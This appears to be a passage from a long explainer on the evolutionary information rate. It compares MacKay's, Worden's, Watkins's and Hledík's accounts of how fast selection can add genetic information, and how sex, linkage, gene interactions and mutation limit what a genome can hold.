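When the whole population is perfect, it has the better of two possible values at each of the G positions in the genome, so it has gained G bits. For earlier stages, MacKay defined the information gained as the amount of selection no longer needed to pick out the perfect genome.

If a share f of the copies of a gene are good, it takes log₂(1/f) bits of selection to pick a good one. At the start, with half the copies good, this is 1 bit per gene. When three quarters are good, 0.42 bits are left, so the population has gained 0.58. Adding up all the genes gives

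I = Σ log₂(f_g/½),

where f_g is the share of good copies of gene g. For each gene this is Kimura's measure, the logarithm of how many times more common a variant has become.

MacKay simplifies the sum to 2(F − G/2), or two bits for every unit of fitness above the random level. This total is exact at the start and end of the climb, but the first units are worth more than two bits (2.9 each) and the last ones less (1.4 each).

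MacKay's measure describes how close the gene pool is to a known target. It is not Shannon's mutual information, and Watkins says his own definition differs from MacKay's. Watkins measures how much someone who doesn't know the target could learn about it from one genome. In his prison story, Bob does not know which variants Alice favoured and has to infer them from a single fly. If three quarters of the copies of each gene are the favoured variant, a fly's gene identifies that variant with 75% reliability, which gives Bob only 0.19 bits. For 1,000 such genes, Bob gets 189 bits from the fly, while MacKay's measure gives 585.

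Worden makes a related objection to MacKay's measure. He argues that a genome with G positions, each with two possible variants, holds G bits whatever its contents, so the count changes only for an observer who knows which variants are good, and that no such observer exists. He adds that the measure has no useful relation to the organism's visible traits.

The first complaint applies to the intermediate values but not to the total. If the population becomes perfect, Bob can read all G bits from one organism, and he is not a privileged observer. Hledík and colleagues find that their measure, the distribution shift of a genome, agrees with MacKay's in important special cases, and the perfect population is one of them. The distribution of fitness, the visible result, also shifts by G bits when every organism reaches the maximum score, because a random genome has a one in 2^G chance of getting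 that score.

### A thousand genes and a thousand organisms

With G = 1,000, a random population starts at a fitness of 500. Sex raises fitness by about 0.62 × √250, or 10 units per generation, which is 20 bits at two bits per unit. The logarithmic formula gives 28 bits because it counts more bits for the early units. The gain shrinks as the population loses genetic variation, to 8.5 units per generation at a fitness of 750 and 6 at 900. Reaching the maximum fitness of 1,000 takes about 80 generations.

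By the two-bit rule, clones gain about half a bit per generation near the end, and MacKay estimates that they need about 2,000 generations to finish. With a quarter of a mutation per child, they would be at 539 by the formula when the sexual population finishes. Even if they could always mutate at the best rate, they would take about 12 times as long as the sexual population.

MacKay simulated this case with 1,000 organisms, starting from a fitness of exactly 500. The sexual population followed the theoretical curve closely, which suggests that treating the population as infinite caused little error at this size.

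MacKay also simulated mutation at two fixed rates, a quarter of a mutation per child and six per child. The theory predicts that with six mutations fitness rises faster at first, by 2.4 units per generation instead of 0.5, but stops rising at about 704, where mutation destroys as many good genes per generation as selection can restore. He found the theory less accurate for the clones, because real fitness values are whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided, but it was not badly wrong. A sexual population can also tolerate much more mutation than clones can.

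The table follows the theoretical curve for the sexual population and compares MacKay's measure with the distribution shift of a single genome. In this model, that shift equals the amount Bob could learn.

| Generation | Average fitness | MacKay's measure (bits) | Distribution shift of one genome (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 510 | 28 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 598 | 258 | 28 |
| 20 | 692 | 469 | 109 |
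| 40 | 855 | 774 | 402 |
| 60 | 963 | 946 | 771 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two measures differ by a factor of 100 in the first generation. The population learns fastest at the beginning by MacKay's measure, while by the other it learns almost nothing at first and gains about 18 bits per generation between generations 40 and 60. The figure of 20 bits per generation at the start therefore depends partly on the definition. Both measures give the same average over the whole climb, 12.5 bits per generation, compared with half a bit for clones that need 2,000 generations.

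The advantage of sex grows with genome size. With 100 million genes, a sexual population would need about 25,000 generations, while a population of clones would need about 200 million. Worden takes the human genome to be 10⁸ bits and estimates that MacKay's limit is up to about 10,000 times his own.

### How the population exceeds one bit

Selection in MacKay's model keeps half the children, which is 1 bit by Kimura's conversion. MacKay attributes his disagreement with Worden to how their models treat survival. In Worden's model, an organism's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors, whereas in MacKay's they determine only how it ranks against them. Worden calls this difference a red herring that has little effect on his results.

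In MacKay's model, one death can remove many bad variants, which is the point Maynard Smith and Sved made against Haldane. In the first generation, half the children live, and the share of good variants rises from 50% to 51% at each of 1,000 genes. If a separate danger removed the bad variants of each gene, the same rise would leave only one child in 300 million alive. That fraction is about 2^−28, which is why MacKay's measure gives 28 bits for this generation.

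The one-bit limit still holds for a single round. The surviving parents are the better half of the children, so their distribution differs from the children's by exactly 1 bit. For clones without new mutations, these shifts add up, so after three rounds the survivors descend from the best eighth of the original population, a shift of 3 bits.

With recombination, the distribution shift grows with the square of the distance from the starting point while f is still close to ½, so the shifts do not add up in this way. Ten generations move the population about ten times as far as one, which gives about 100 times the shift (28 bits instead of 0.3 in the table). Each round of selection is as weak as before, but it pushes 1,000 genes in the same direction as the last round, and recombination ensures that there is always a better half to choose.

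This rate is also below the limit set by the feedback. A list of which 1,000 of the 2,000 children survived contains up to about 1,994 bits. The sexual population gains 12.5 bits of information per generation about which variants are good, less than 1% of that maximum.

### Bits per birth

The advantage MacKay finds for sex is per generation. In the example, the sexual population takes 160,000 births (2,000 children in each of 80 generations) to learn 1,000 bits. A much simpler process needs fewer births. Suppose a single organism has one child at a time, with exactly one random gene flipped, and the fitter of parent and child survives. When k genes are still bad, an improvement takes 1,000/k births on average, so correcting 500 bad genes takes about 6,800 births.

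| | Generations | Births | Bits per generation | Bits per birth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 organisms with sex | 80 | 160,000 | 12.5 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 clones, by MacKay's estimate | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| One organism with one child at a time | 6,800 | 6,800 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The lone organism makes the most progress per birth but the least per generation. This pattern holds beyond the example. Witt points out that the freely mixing algorithm can't beat simple evolutionary algorithms on this task in the number of candidates tested. Its number of generations grows only as √G, but this requires a large population, so the total number of candidates grows at least as fast as G log G.

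The lone organism depends on a perfect comparison between parent and child, who differ by one unit of fitness in a thousand. In nature, luck would often decide between them. Selection in a sexual population works on groups, where much of the luck averages out, which may justify the extra births. Baum, Boneh and Garrett (2001), in *Where Genetic Algorithms excel*, analysed a similar additive problem and found that a breeding method based on culling tolerates noise well and beat every competitor they knew of on the noisy version.

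## Whether the advantage of sex survives interacting genes, linkage and small populations

MacKay's result relies on additive fitness, free mixing of genes and a large enough population, and real organisms can depart from all three. In the 2022 postscript, Worden focuses on additive fitness, which he calls "absurd", and concludes that MacKay's rate applies to no living species.

### The objection to additive fitness

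Worden's first example is protein folding. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds into the right shape, which depends on the whole sequence. If fitness were a sum over DNA letters, a good letter anywhere could make up for a bad one anywhere else. Another example is the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions that cells use to get energy from food. Each reaction needs its own enzyme, so fitness is at least a product of the enzymes' contributions. An eye or a brain is more demanding still, because one wrong detail can stop it working. Worden adds that a sum of G zeros and ones has only G + 1 possible values, so vast numbers of different organisms in MacKay's model have the same fitness.

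Some of these complications have little effect on the result. The ties arise only because MacKay gave every gene the same effect. With unequal effects they disappear, and the spread of fitness still grows as √G unless a few genes dominate. Multiplying the genes' effects instead of adding them also matters little, as long as no factor is zero. Truncation selection uses only the ranking of the organisms, and a product ranks them in the same order as its logarithm, which is a sum.

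MacKay had a different answer for proteins. His argument needed fitness to be only roughly additive, and he suggested that fitness might be a sum over many small groups of genes that interact only within each group. He also thought that evolution would favour genomes organised this way. That is a conjecture, since faster adaptation benefits a whole lineage over a long time and need not help the organisms that first have such a genome. But DNA's layout does help with proteins. Weissman and Hallatschek (2013) point out in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* that, in humans, recombination may separate two sites within a gene less than once in a million generations. Parents therefore nearly always pass on the instructions for a protein whole, and selection acts on complete versions of them.

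Worden also argues that a rate of 1,000 bits per generation would let a fish evolve its 40-bit sense organ in a single generation, which is not plausible. MacKay's model doesn't imply this. Its population gains about 900 bits in the first generation by improving a million genes at once, so any 40 particular genes gain less than 0.04 bits in total. Those 40 genes are all in place only after about 2,500 generations, when the rest of the genome is too, which is longer than the 1,300 generations in Worden's own example.

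### Genes that have to match

Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, replaced MacKay's single genes with interacting blocks. They worked out the case of two genes per block, where 00 and 11 are good and 01 and 10 are bad. Whether a variant is good depends only on whether it matches the other gene in its block.

If both variants are equally common, half the pairs match by chance. Selection raises the share of matching pairs, but it favours 00 and 11 equally, so each variant stays at 50%. When the genes mix again, the share of matches falls back to half. The population makes no progress until chance makes one variant more common.

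Suppose 51.6% of the copies are 0, a typical imbalance among 1,000 random organisms. A 0 is then slightly more likely than a 1 to have a matching partner, so selection makes 0s even more common. According to the formulas, with 1,000 genes the excess over 50% grows by about 3.6% per generation at first, and nearly all pairs match after about 130 generations. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 independent genes would take 62 generations. Andrews and Salzberg report no simulated speeds, so these figures come only from their equations.

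Pairs therefore slow the population's adaptation by a factor of about two, but larger groups can slow it much more. If a block is good whenever it has an even number of 1s, the average benefit of a variant is x^(b−1) times its full effect, where b is the number of genes in the block and x is the difference between the two variants' shares. In the example x is about 3%, so a variant has on average about 3% of its full effect in a pair but only 0.003% in a block of four, which is far too little for selection to act on.

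Baum and colleagues also extended their additive problem to interacting groups. They found that genetic algorithms, search programs modelled on breeding, failed to search the many groups in parallel, but a method they designed for this succeeded.

### Why interacting genes often look additive

The matching rule is an extreme case, because with equally common variants no gene has any average effect. Most interactions leave some average effect. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an explainer on gene interactions, gives the example of a trait that is the product of two genes, so an animal has it only if both genes are good. If half the copies of each gene are good, a good variant of one raises the chance of having the trait from zero to one half. The genes' average effects together account for two thirds of the variance in the trait, and this is the part that selection can use directly.

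The same calculation shows that Worden's objection is strongest for organs that need many new parts at once. Suppose an organ works only if ten genes are all good. About 1% of the variance is additive when half the copies of each gene are good, and about 60% when 90% are good. Selection therefore has almost no additive variance to act on in the first case, but it can improve an organ that mostly works already nearly as if the genes were independent.

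Barton (2016) makes a more general case in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (epistasis means gene interaction). Barton simulated a trait that depended on 3,000 genes, with strong random interactions between pairs. In 100 generations, selection moved the trait's average by about 11 genetic standard deviations, yet the additive variance ended only 25% lower than it would have been without selection. Very many combinations of genes give the same trait value, so choosing parents by the trait barely changes the frequency of any one variant. Recombination among these combinations also keeps producing new variation.

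Interactions between genes slow the initial response to selection, because the first generation's response depends only on the additive part of the genetic variance. As gene frequencies drift, however, some of the non-additive variance becomes additive, so the total response depends on all the genetic variance. In simulations in *Family-based selection*, stronger interactions also slowed the response, but after 100 generations the populations reached nearly the same level. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of monkeyflowers, provides some evidence from a real plant. It found that most genetic variance was additive and that interactions increased the additive variance on average for most traits.

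Barton's argument does not confirm MacKay's formula, because it applies when selection on each gene is weaker than drift and the interactions have no systematic bias. But in MacKay's example of 1,000 genes and 1,000 organisms, each good variant has an advantage of about 4%, roughly 40 times the level below which drift outweighs selection. For large populations, Barton relies on *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection* (Paixao and Barton, 2016) and concludes that random interactions have a modest effect there too.

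Recombination can also do harm by breaking up useful combinations of genes. Suppose two variants are each harmful alone but useful together, and one organism has both. If it mates with an ordinary partner and the genes mix freely, a quarter of the children get both variants, instead of half if the pair stayed together. While the combination is rare, it can spread only if it more than doubles the number of offspring. Moradigaravand and Engelstädter (2012), in *The Effect of Bacterial Recombination on Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, modelled cases where unfit combinations lie between the worst genome and the best. Recombination generally slowed adaptation in infinite populations. In finite ones, its usual benefit of bringing good mutations together could outweigh this harm, but only under certain conditions.

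### Linkage

Parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome swap segments at a few points, called crossovers. According to *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011), the number of independently inherited pieces is the number of chromosomes times the crossovers per chromosome. Humans have dozens of such pieces, each with many genes.

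Linkage hardly affects the first generation of MacKay's model. If good and bad variants are scattered at random, inheriting genes in 50 independent blocks of 20,000 gives offspring the same spread of fitness as inheriting a million genes independently, because each block has a larger effect than a single gene, which makes up for there being fewer blocks.

Progress slows later, when the population runs out of different versions of each piece to choose from. Among 1,000 organisms, the best version of a piece is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. A genome with the best version of all 50 pieces would have about 11,500 more good genes than a random one. At MacKay's rate, the population gains that many in under 40 generations, with nearly 490,000 bad genes still to replace. After that, progress depends on how quickly crossovers cut the pieces up.

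MacKay's population also starts with half its genes good, but Worden points out that good variants are rare and take many generations to appear. Weissman and Barton (2012) instead start from new mutations in *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations*. When N organisms each have an average of U new beneficial mutations, each giving an advantage s, Λ₀ = 2NUs of the mutations arising per generation would eventually take over if they did not interfere with each other.

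They do interfere, because a new variant begins as a single copy on one chromosome. If another good variant is spreading nearby, the new one probably arose on a chromosome without it. It then disappears along with that chromosome, unless a crossover moves it to a winning one in time. With an average of R crossovers per genome per generation, Weissman and Barton find that the actual rate of substitution is about

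Λ = Λ₀ / (1 + 2Λ₀/R).

With ten crossovers, for example, the actual rate is 0.8 substitutions per generation when Λ₀ is 1, 3.3 when it is 10, and 4.8 when it is 100. The rate given by the formula never exceeds R/2, which is 5 here. The strength of selection affects the result only through Λ₀, because a variant with twice the advantage disturbs its neighbours over twice the distance but for half as long.

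Weissman and Barton found in simulations that the rate of substitution keeps rising slowly beyond R/2, and Weissman and Hallatschek later explained why. They treat the genome as a chain of short stretches that each evolve as if they were asexual and have little effect on one another. If there are ten crossovers, and one birth in ten carries a new beneficial mutation with an advantage of 1%, their formula gives about 19 substitutions per generation in a population of a million and 30 in a population of 100 million. Without interference the figures would be 2,000 and 200,000. The rate is roughly proportional to the amount of recombination but depends only logarithmically on the supply of mutations.

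Even the lower limit is far above one bit per generation. In a population of a million, a substitution that starts from a single copy adds 20 bits by Kimura's measure, so five per generation would add 100 bits. But this limit depends on the number of crossovers and does not grow with the square root of genome size, so a species with many more genes and the same number of crossovers would adapt only slightly faster.

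Species that rarely mix their genes have a much lower limit on their rate of adaptation. If a species with ten crossovers mates with a partner only once in 100 generations, its effective R is 0.1, and the 2012 formula allows one substitution every 20 generations. Weissman and Barton consider self-fertilising species and many viruses most likely to reach the limit, and cite an estimate that interference slows HIV's adaptation about fourfold during chronic infection. Fruit flies appear to be well below the limit. Geneticists found 50 regions of the maize genome that had responded to 70 generations of selection for oil content, but it is unclear whether interference slowed that response.

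### How large the population must be

In a small population, bad variants, which biologists call hitchhikers, can spread to every member because they share genomes with good ones. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* describes this effect in a computer search for strings made entirely of ones. When a string with a valuable block of ones appeared, its descendants spread quickly and carried along zeros at other positions, which delayed the discovery of other good blocks.

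MacKay found that his theory fits poorly only when the population size N is smaller than about √G, where G is the number of genes. One reason is that a population can't learn more than the list of survivors contains. Ten organisms with a million genes cannot learn 1,000 bits per generation from a list that holds fewer than 20 bits.

Drift leads to the same threshold. The more genes affect fitness, the less each one matters, and in MacKay's first generation a good variant has an advantage of only about 1.2/√G. In a population of size N, drift overwhelms advantages much smaller than 1/N, so selection needs a population of about √G. Above that size, the number of good variants lost falls quickly as the population grows. If each gene drifted separately, about 220 of 1,000 genes would end up with the bad variant in a population of 32, about 20 in a population of 100, and fewer than one in a population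 of 200.

However, genes do not drift separately, and Baum and colleagues derived a stricter condition for making hitchhikers unlikely, which requires a population of about √G·(log G)². With natural logarithms, that is about 1,500 organisms for 1,000 genes. For Worden's human genome of 10⁸ bits, MacKay's condition requires 10,000 organisms and the stricter one requires about 3.4 million. Worden puts the early human breeding population at about 10,000, which meets only MacKay's condition.

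Other kinds of selection may need far larger populations. *Long-range linkage effects in adapting sexual populations* (Rouzine, 2023) simulated good variants that start rare and each give a fixed advantage. If N is the population size, L the number of genes and f₀ the variants' starting share, the population loses the good variant at a fraction 1 − 2 ln(Nf₀)/√L of the genes once L exceeds 4 ln²(Nf₀). With a million organisms, 1,000 genes and a starting share of 1%, that is 42% of the genes, and more crossovers do not reduce this loss. The result probably differs from MacKay's because no couple in his model has more than four surviving children, while fixed advantages on many genes can let a few exceptional genomes take over the population.

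### Which part of the result is robust

Laboratory evolution experiments support MacKay's general conclusion. Parée and Teotónio report in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination* that sexual populations usually adapt faster than asexual ones, most clearly in harsh new environments. Sex helped yeast adapt to 37°C but made no difference at 30°C. In asexual yeast, harmful mutations often spread along with beneficial ones, while in sexual populations the frequencies of variants tended to change independently. But in one experiment in a benign environment, sex lowered average fitness.

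The experiments provide much less evidence about the square root. Parée and Teotónio consider how many genes selection can act on independently an unresolved problem, and one yeast experiment found selection at fewer than ten. More sex doesn't always lead to more adaptation. It did in green algae, but Kosheleva and Desai saw no difference between yeast that had sex every 40 generations and yeast that had it every 120.

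MacKay's finding that recombination lets selection improve many genes at once, often at well over one bit per generation, holds under linkage and most kinds of gene interaction. The exact square-root rate also requires plenty of existing variation, a fixed fraction of survivors, a large enough population and genes with effects that roughly add up. That rate describes the early response to selection better than evolution over millions of years, where the rate depends on crossovers and new mutations. Worden's slower pace remains plausible for a new organ with many parts that are useless until they fit together, since recombination breaks up partial combinations as readily as it makes them.

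## The general bound on gaining information, and the separate limit on keeping it

Kimura and MacKay used different models and counted bits differently. Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that holds for both asexual and sexual populations, with any linkage, mutation or interactions between genes. It allows a population of N organisms to gain roughly N times as much information per generation as the earlier limits did. Hledík and colleagues treat keeping information as a separate problem, because copying errors damage genomes in every generation, even after a population has stopped adapting.

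### Information in populations, genomes and traits

The bound applies to distribution shift, measured from what mutation and drift would have produced without selection. This baseline matters when mutation is biased. Suppose copying errors alone would put variant A at some position 90% of the time. Measured from an even split, the genome seems to hold 0.53 bits at that position, although selection has done nothing. Measuring from the neutral distribution gives zero bits. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) adopts the KL measure for this reason, and finds that the two measures agree when mutation alone would make every type equally common.

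Hledík and colleagues apply the measure at three levels. D(X) is the shift in the state of the whole population (the share of each genotype), D(G) is the shift in the genome of a randomly drawn organism, and D(Z) is the shift in a trait.

*Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) gives an example with 40 organisms and a single gene. The good variant has a 5% advantage, and one copy in 200 mutates. In the long run, D(X) is 0.8 bits for the population and D(G) is 0.4 bits for a single genome. D(X) is larger because selection also reduces the variation within the population, which can't be detected from one organism. If the trait is which variant an organism has, D(Z) is also 0.4 bits. It would be lower if luck or the environment also affected the trait.

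With 100 such genes, the population has about 10¹²⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to compare one by one. But the number of good variants in an organism has only 101 possible values, and the distribution of that number shifts by 40.7 bits. A trait's distribution cannot shift by more than the genome's, and the genome's cannot shift by more than the population's, so the genome and population distributions must each shift by at least 40.7 bits.

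### Deriving the bound

Let X⁰, X¹, …, Xᵀ be the states of a population from generation 0 to generation T. Selection changes the probability of each possible history, and the chain rule for KL divergence gives two ways to add up the total change.

The first way goes forward in time. It starts with any shift in the initial state and adds, for each generation, the shift that selection causes in the next state when the present one is known. The second way starts from the end. It takes the shift in the final state and adds the shift in the route by which the population got there. Both must give the same total:

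D(X⁰) + Σ D(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ) = D(Xᵀ) + Σ D(Xᵗ | Xᵗ⁺¹).

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last sum gives an inequality:

D(Xᵀ) − D(X⁰) ≤ Σ D(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ).

The information a population gains therefore cannot exceed the total effect of selection over all generations. It is less than this total if selection affects both the population's final state and the path it takes to get there.

The remaining step is to work out the effect in one generation. Suppose each child's parent is a random draw from the population. Without selection, the draw picks genotype g with a probability equal to its share of the population, x. With selection, the probability is x·w, where w is the genotype's fitness relative to the average. The KL divergence for one draw is

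C = Σ x·w·log₂ w,

summed over all genotypes. Hledík and colleagues call C the cost of selection. A new generation of N children needs kN draws, where k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, and the divergences of independent draws add up. Mutation and recombination happen after the draw and work the same way with or without selection, so they add nothing. This gives the bound

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩,

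where ΔD is the gain in D(X) over one generation and ⟨C⟩ is the average of C over the states the population might be in.

If two variants are equally common and one has a 5% advantage, C is 0.0004 bits. If selection keeps a fraction α of the population and treats the survivors equally, C is −log₂ α, or 1 bit when half survive, which is Kimura's conversion from deaths to bits. In a species of constant size, C also cannot exceed log₂ R, where R is the largest number of offspring an organism can have relative to the average. The older limits are therefore limits on C, the effect of selection on one draw. The new bound adds up this effect over all the draws.

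### Why weak selection is more efficient

Whether a population can gain anything close to kN bits per unit of cost depends on the strength of selection. Hledík and colleagues show this with a single useful variant that starts as one copy among N = 100 clones. No further mutations occur, so the variant eventually either takes over or disappears. By chance alone it would take over 1% of the time. If selection raises that probability to ψ, the information gained is

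D = ψ log₂(Nψ) + (1 − ψ) log₂[N(1 − ψ)/(N − 1)].

The table uses this formula and the standard approximation for drift. The cost is the sum of C over all generations.

| Selection | Chance of taking over | Bits gained | Total cost | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% advantage | 2.3% | 0.0089 | 0.000093 | 95 |
| 3% advantage | 5.8% | 0.081 | 0.00105 | 77 |
| Only the carrier breeds | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

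In the last row, the variant takes over in a single generation. Each of the 100 draws has to pick the one carrier, which shifts its distribution by 6.6 bits, so the bound allows 664 bits. But the variant would eventually have taken over by chance in one population out of 100, so the outcome accounts for only 6.6 bits. The other 657 bits come from the path it took, because drift would practically never spread a variant to everyone in one generation.

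With a 1% advantage, the variant's frequency fluctuates almost as it would by chance. Each draw is slightly biased in the variant's favour, and nearly all of that bias affects the outcome. Even less selection is needed in total if it weakens as the variant becomes common, when there is little risk of losing it. Hledík and colleagues calculated the best such schedule, which needed considerably less selection but stayed within the bound, as it must.

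In the efficient rows, a population gains very little information from one gene, so it needs many genes, each under weak selection, to gain much. Hledík and colleagues point out that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

Kimura and Worden left out chance, so they belong in the last row. Worden claimed that the limit held in finite populations too, but Hledík shows that the measure behind it can rise in such populations without any selection. Worden's baseline is a population in which every possible genotype is equally common. Suppose 1,024 asexual organisms all have different genomes. Drift alone will eventually leave only the descendants of one of them, and by Worden's formula the population has then gained 10 bits. Hledík finds that the limit does hold if genotype frequencies change without chance and there is no recombination.

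In MacKay's example with 1,000 genes and 1,000 organisms, half the children survive, so C is 1 bit. With two parents per child, the bound allows 2 × 1,000 × 1 = 2,000 bits per generation. That is close to the 1,994-bit limit set by the list of survivors.

The population gains about 20 bits in the first generation by MacKay's measure, or 1% of what the bound allows. The comparison is loose, because the bound applies to the state of the whole population, which can shift by much more than any single genome. Selection on each gene is also strong in this example, since a good variant's advantage of about 4% has a much larger effect than drift. With a million genes and the same 1,000 organisms, the advantage would be only about 0.12%, close to the level at which drift and selection are equally important. MacKay's formula then gives an initial gain of about 620 bits per generation, nearly a third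 of what the bound allows.

### The mutation rate a population can tolerate

A population under constant selection does not gain information forever. Hledík and colleagues simulated a single gene in 100 organisms with one copying error per 10,000 copies. The information rose over a period of roughly 10,000 generations, the inverse of the mutation rate, and then levelled off. The cost of selection stayed above zero, because selection still had to remove new mutations. The bound on gains therefore says little about a population in this state. (Another bound, from a result called the fitness flux theorem, follows the rate at which a population climbs towards higher fitness, and it does fall to zero at this point.)

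How much information a population can keep depends on the balance between selection and mutation. In MacKay's model, a population of clones stops improving when the benefit of new variation, √(mG), equals the damage, 2mG·δf. Here m is the mutation rate per gene, G is the number of genes and δf is how far the share of good genes exceeds one half. The population can keep 90% of its genes good only if there are at most about 1.6 mutations per child, regardless of genome size.

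With sex, selection gains 0.62·√(f(1 − f)G) per generation, where f is the share of good genes. At f = 0.9, this gain balances the same damage when each child has about 0.23·√G mutations, which is about 7 for 1,000 genes and 2,300 for 100 million. MacKay therefore puts the highest tolerable mutation rate per gene at about 1/G for clones and 1/√G for sexual species.

The largest genome a population can maintain is therefore proportional to 1/m for clones and 1/m² for sexual species, where m is the error rate. A tenfold drop in the error rate allows a genome ten times as long in clones and a hundred times as long in sexual species.

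### Storing a little information in many places

Watkins reached the same scaling by modelling breeding as a communication channel, in which Alice sends Bob a message by breeding flies. The channel's capacity is the amount of information Bob can get from one fly after very many generations. Alice chooses an ideal genome, a string of L zeros and ones. In each generation she breeds from the half of the population that best matches it, while every position mutates with probability u.

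One way to use the channel is to keep a short genome perfect. A child has no new mutations with a probability of about e^(−Lu). If this is more than one half, Alice can always fill the breeding half with perfect copies. This works for genomes of up to (ln 2)/u positions, so when u is one in 1,000, Bob gets 693 bits from a genome of 693 positions.

Watkins found that a much longer, less accurate genome can carry far more. Let p be the share of positions that agree with the ideal. In the long run, the damage from mutation equals the gain from selection:

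2u(p − ½) = 0.8·√(p(1 − p)/L).

As the genome gets longer, p falls towards one half, and its excess over one half shrinks as 1/√L. The information per position is proportional to the square of that excess, so it falls as 1/L. Since the number of positions grows as L, the total information approaches a constant, about 0.115/u² bits.

When u is one in 1,000, that constant is 115,000 bits, which is 166 times the capacity of the short genome. A genome of a million positions would hold about 101,000 bits, close to that constant. Only 68.5% of its positions would match the ideal, so each would hold about a tenth of a bit. Watkins compares such a genome to an error-correcting code, in which a message survives because it is spread over many unreliable symbols.

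Watkins estimates that the population only needs to have more than about 1/(4u) organisms, which is 250 in this example. The calculation assumes that a child can get every gene from a different parent. Watkins's simulations used two parents per child and a population of 500, and the capacity was somewhat lower, but at low mutation rates it was still far above that of clones.

Clones can't use long genomes in this way. Even if Alice bred the entire next generation from the single best clone, the capacity would be at most on the order of (log N)/u. A clonal population would need a size that grows exponentially with 1/u to match a sexual one.

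This does not remove the limit on sequences that have to be exactly right. Watkins accepted that the parts of a genome needed for basic cell functions can be no longer than about 1/u. The extra capacity is for instructions that can be imprecise at any one position, which might include those that control when genes are active and how an embryo develops. Watkins did not know whether evolution tends to produce such diffuse codes.

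### The cost of keeping one bit

Watkins assumes a fixed strength of selection and asks how much information it can maintain. Hledík and colleagues also calculate the information kept per unit of cost, and the result again depends on whether selection on each gene is weak or strong.

When selection is strong, it removes every harmful mutation almost immediately, so a gene with two variants holds nearly its maximum of 1 bit. In a population of N organisms with mutation rate μ per gene, Nμ mutations arise per generation, and removing each one takes about 1/(N ln 2) bits of selection. Maintaining the gene's information therefore takes about μ/ln 2 bits of selection per generation, so 1 bit of selection per generation can maintain about (ln 2)/μ bits.

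Weak selection with advantage s lets harmful variants become common. If mutations are also rare enough that Nμ is well below 1, selection raises the average share of the good variant from one half by about Ns/2. The information kept is about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, and the cost is Nμs²/(2 ln 2) per generation. The ratio does not depend on s:

information kept / cost ≈ N/μ.

For a population of 100 and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, the ratio is nearly a million bits per unit of cost, compared with about 6,900 under strong selection. When mutations are more common, the ratio falls to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

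Hledík and colleagues confirmed the estimate by simulating 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each, free recombination, a mutation rate of one in 2,000 and a 1% advantage for each good variant. The organisms started with random genomes, each containing about 500 good variants, and the simulation ran for about 200,000 generations. In the long run, D(Z), which measures how much the distribution of the number of good variants per organism differs from the neutral case, was 88 bits, or 0.088 bits per gene. At that level, each gene has its good variant about 67% of the time.

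Keeping these 88 bits required only 0.0012 bits per generation. The ratio of the two, about 71,000, was close to the theoretical value of 74,000. By the strong-selection formula, 0.0012 bits per generation would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

At a cost of 0.0012, this population can gain at most 2 × 40 × 0.0012, or about 0.1 bits per generation. It would need at least 900 generations to gain the 88 bits, but it can then keep all of them indefinitely at the same cost per generation.

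The advantage shrinks when genes interfere with one another. In simulations with 10,000 genes and weak selection, a population with free recombination kept about as much information as 10,000 independent genes would. Once the strength of selection exceeded about 0.1 bits per generation, chance associations between genes reduced the amount. Populations under extremely strong selection kept less information than those under moderate selection, because extremely strong selection removed useful variation at other genes. Without recombination, populations kept less information at every strength of selection.

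Hledík and colleagues found a general bound on gaining information but not on keeping it, and they do not know whether any form of selection can exceed the weak-selection formula. For many real species, the formula's figure is too large to be the effective limit. For example, a population of 10,000 with a mutation rate of one in 100 million could maintain 10¹² bits per unit of cost, over a hundred times what the human genome can hold. Genome length, linkage, gene interactions or the cost of strongly selected genes must therefore matter more.

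### The 25-megabyte argument

In 2007, before Watkins and Hledík and colleagues published these results, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to calculate how much useful information a mammal's genome can hold. His argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* relies on a rule called "one mutation, one death". If a mutation is lethal, it kills its first carrier. If it has only a 0.01% chance of killing a carrier, it may spread to 10,000 carriers before one of them dies from it. Either way, removing the mutation takes one death on average, so a barely useful letter of DNA takes as much selection to maintain as a vital one.

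Yudkowsky assumed that mammals miscopy one in 100 million DNA letters per generation. A genome with 100 million meaningful letters would acquire about one harmful mutation per copy, which is about as many as one bit of selection could remove. At two bits per letter, the limit is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. He inferred that nearly all the apparent junk in the three billion letters of human DNA really is junk. He also suggested that animals had probably reached the limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and had since only replaced old information with new.

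Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument. Parents mated at random, each couple had four children, and the fitter half of all the children survived. The results did not match the prediction. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation in another language and found that the amount of information a population could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, not to the inverse, as Yudkowsky's argument had implied. Yudkowsky added this result to the post and wrote that if it was generally true, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

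According to a summary of the debate on the discussion site LessWrong, the mistake was to overlook that a single death can remove many mutations. Maynard Smith and Sved had found the same mistake in Haldane's argument. If the average organism carries M harmful mutations and mating is random, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly √M, so the population can tolerate about √M new mutations per child.

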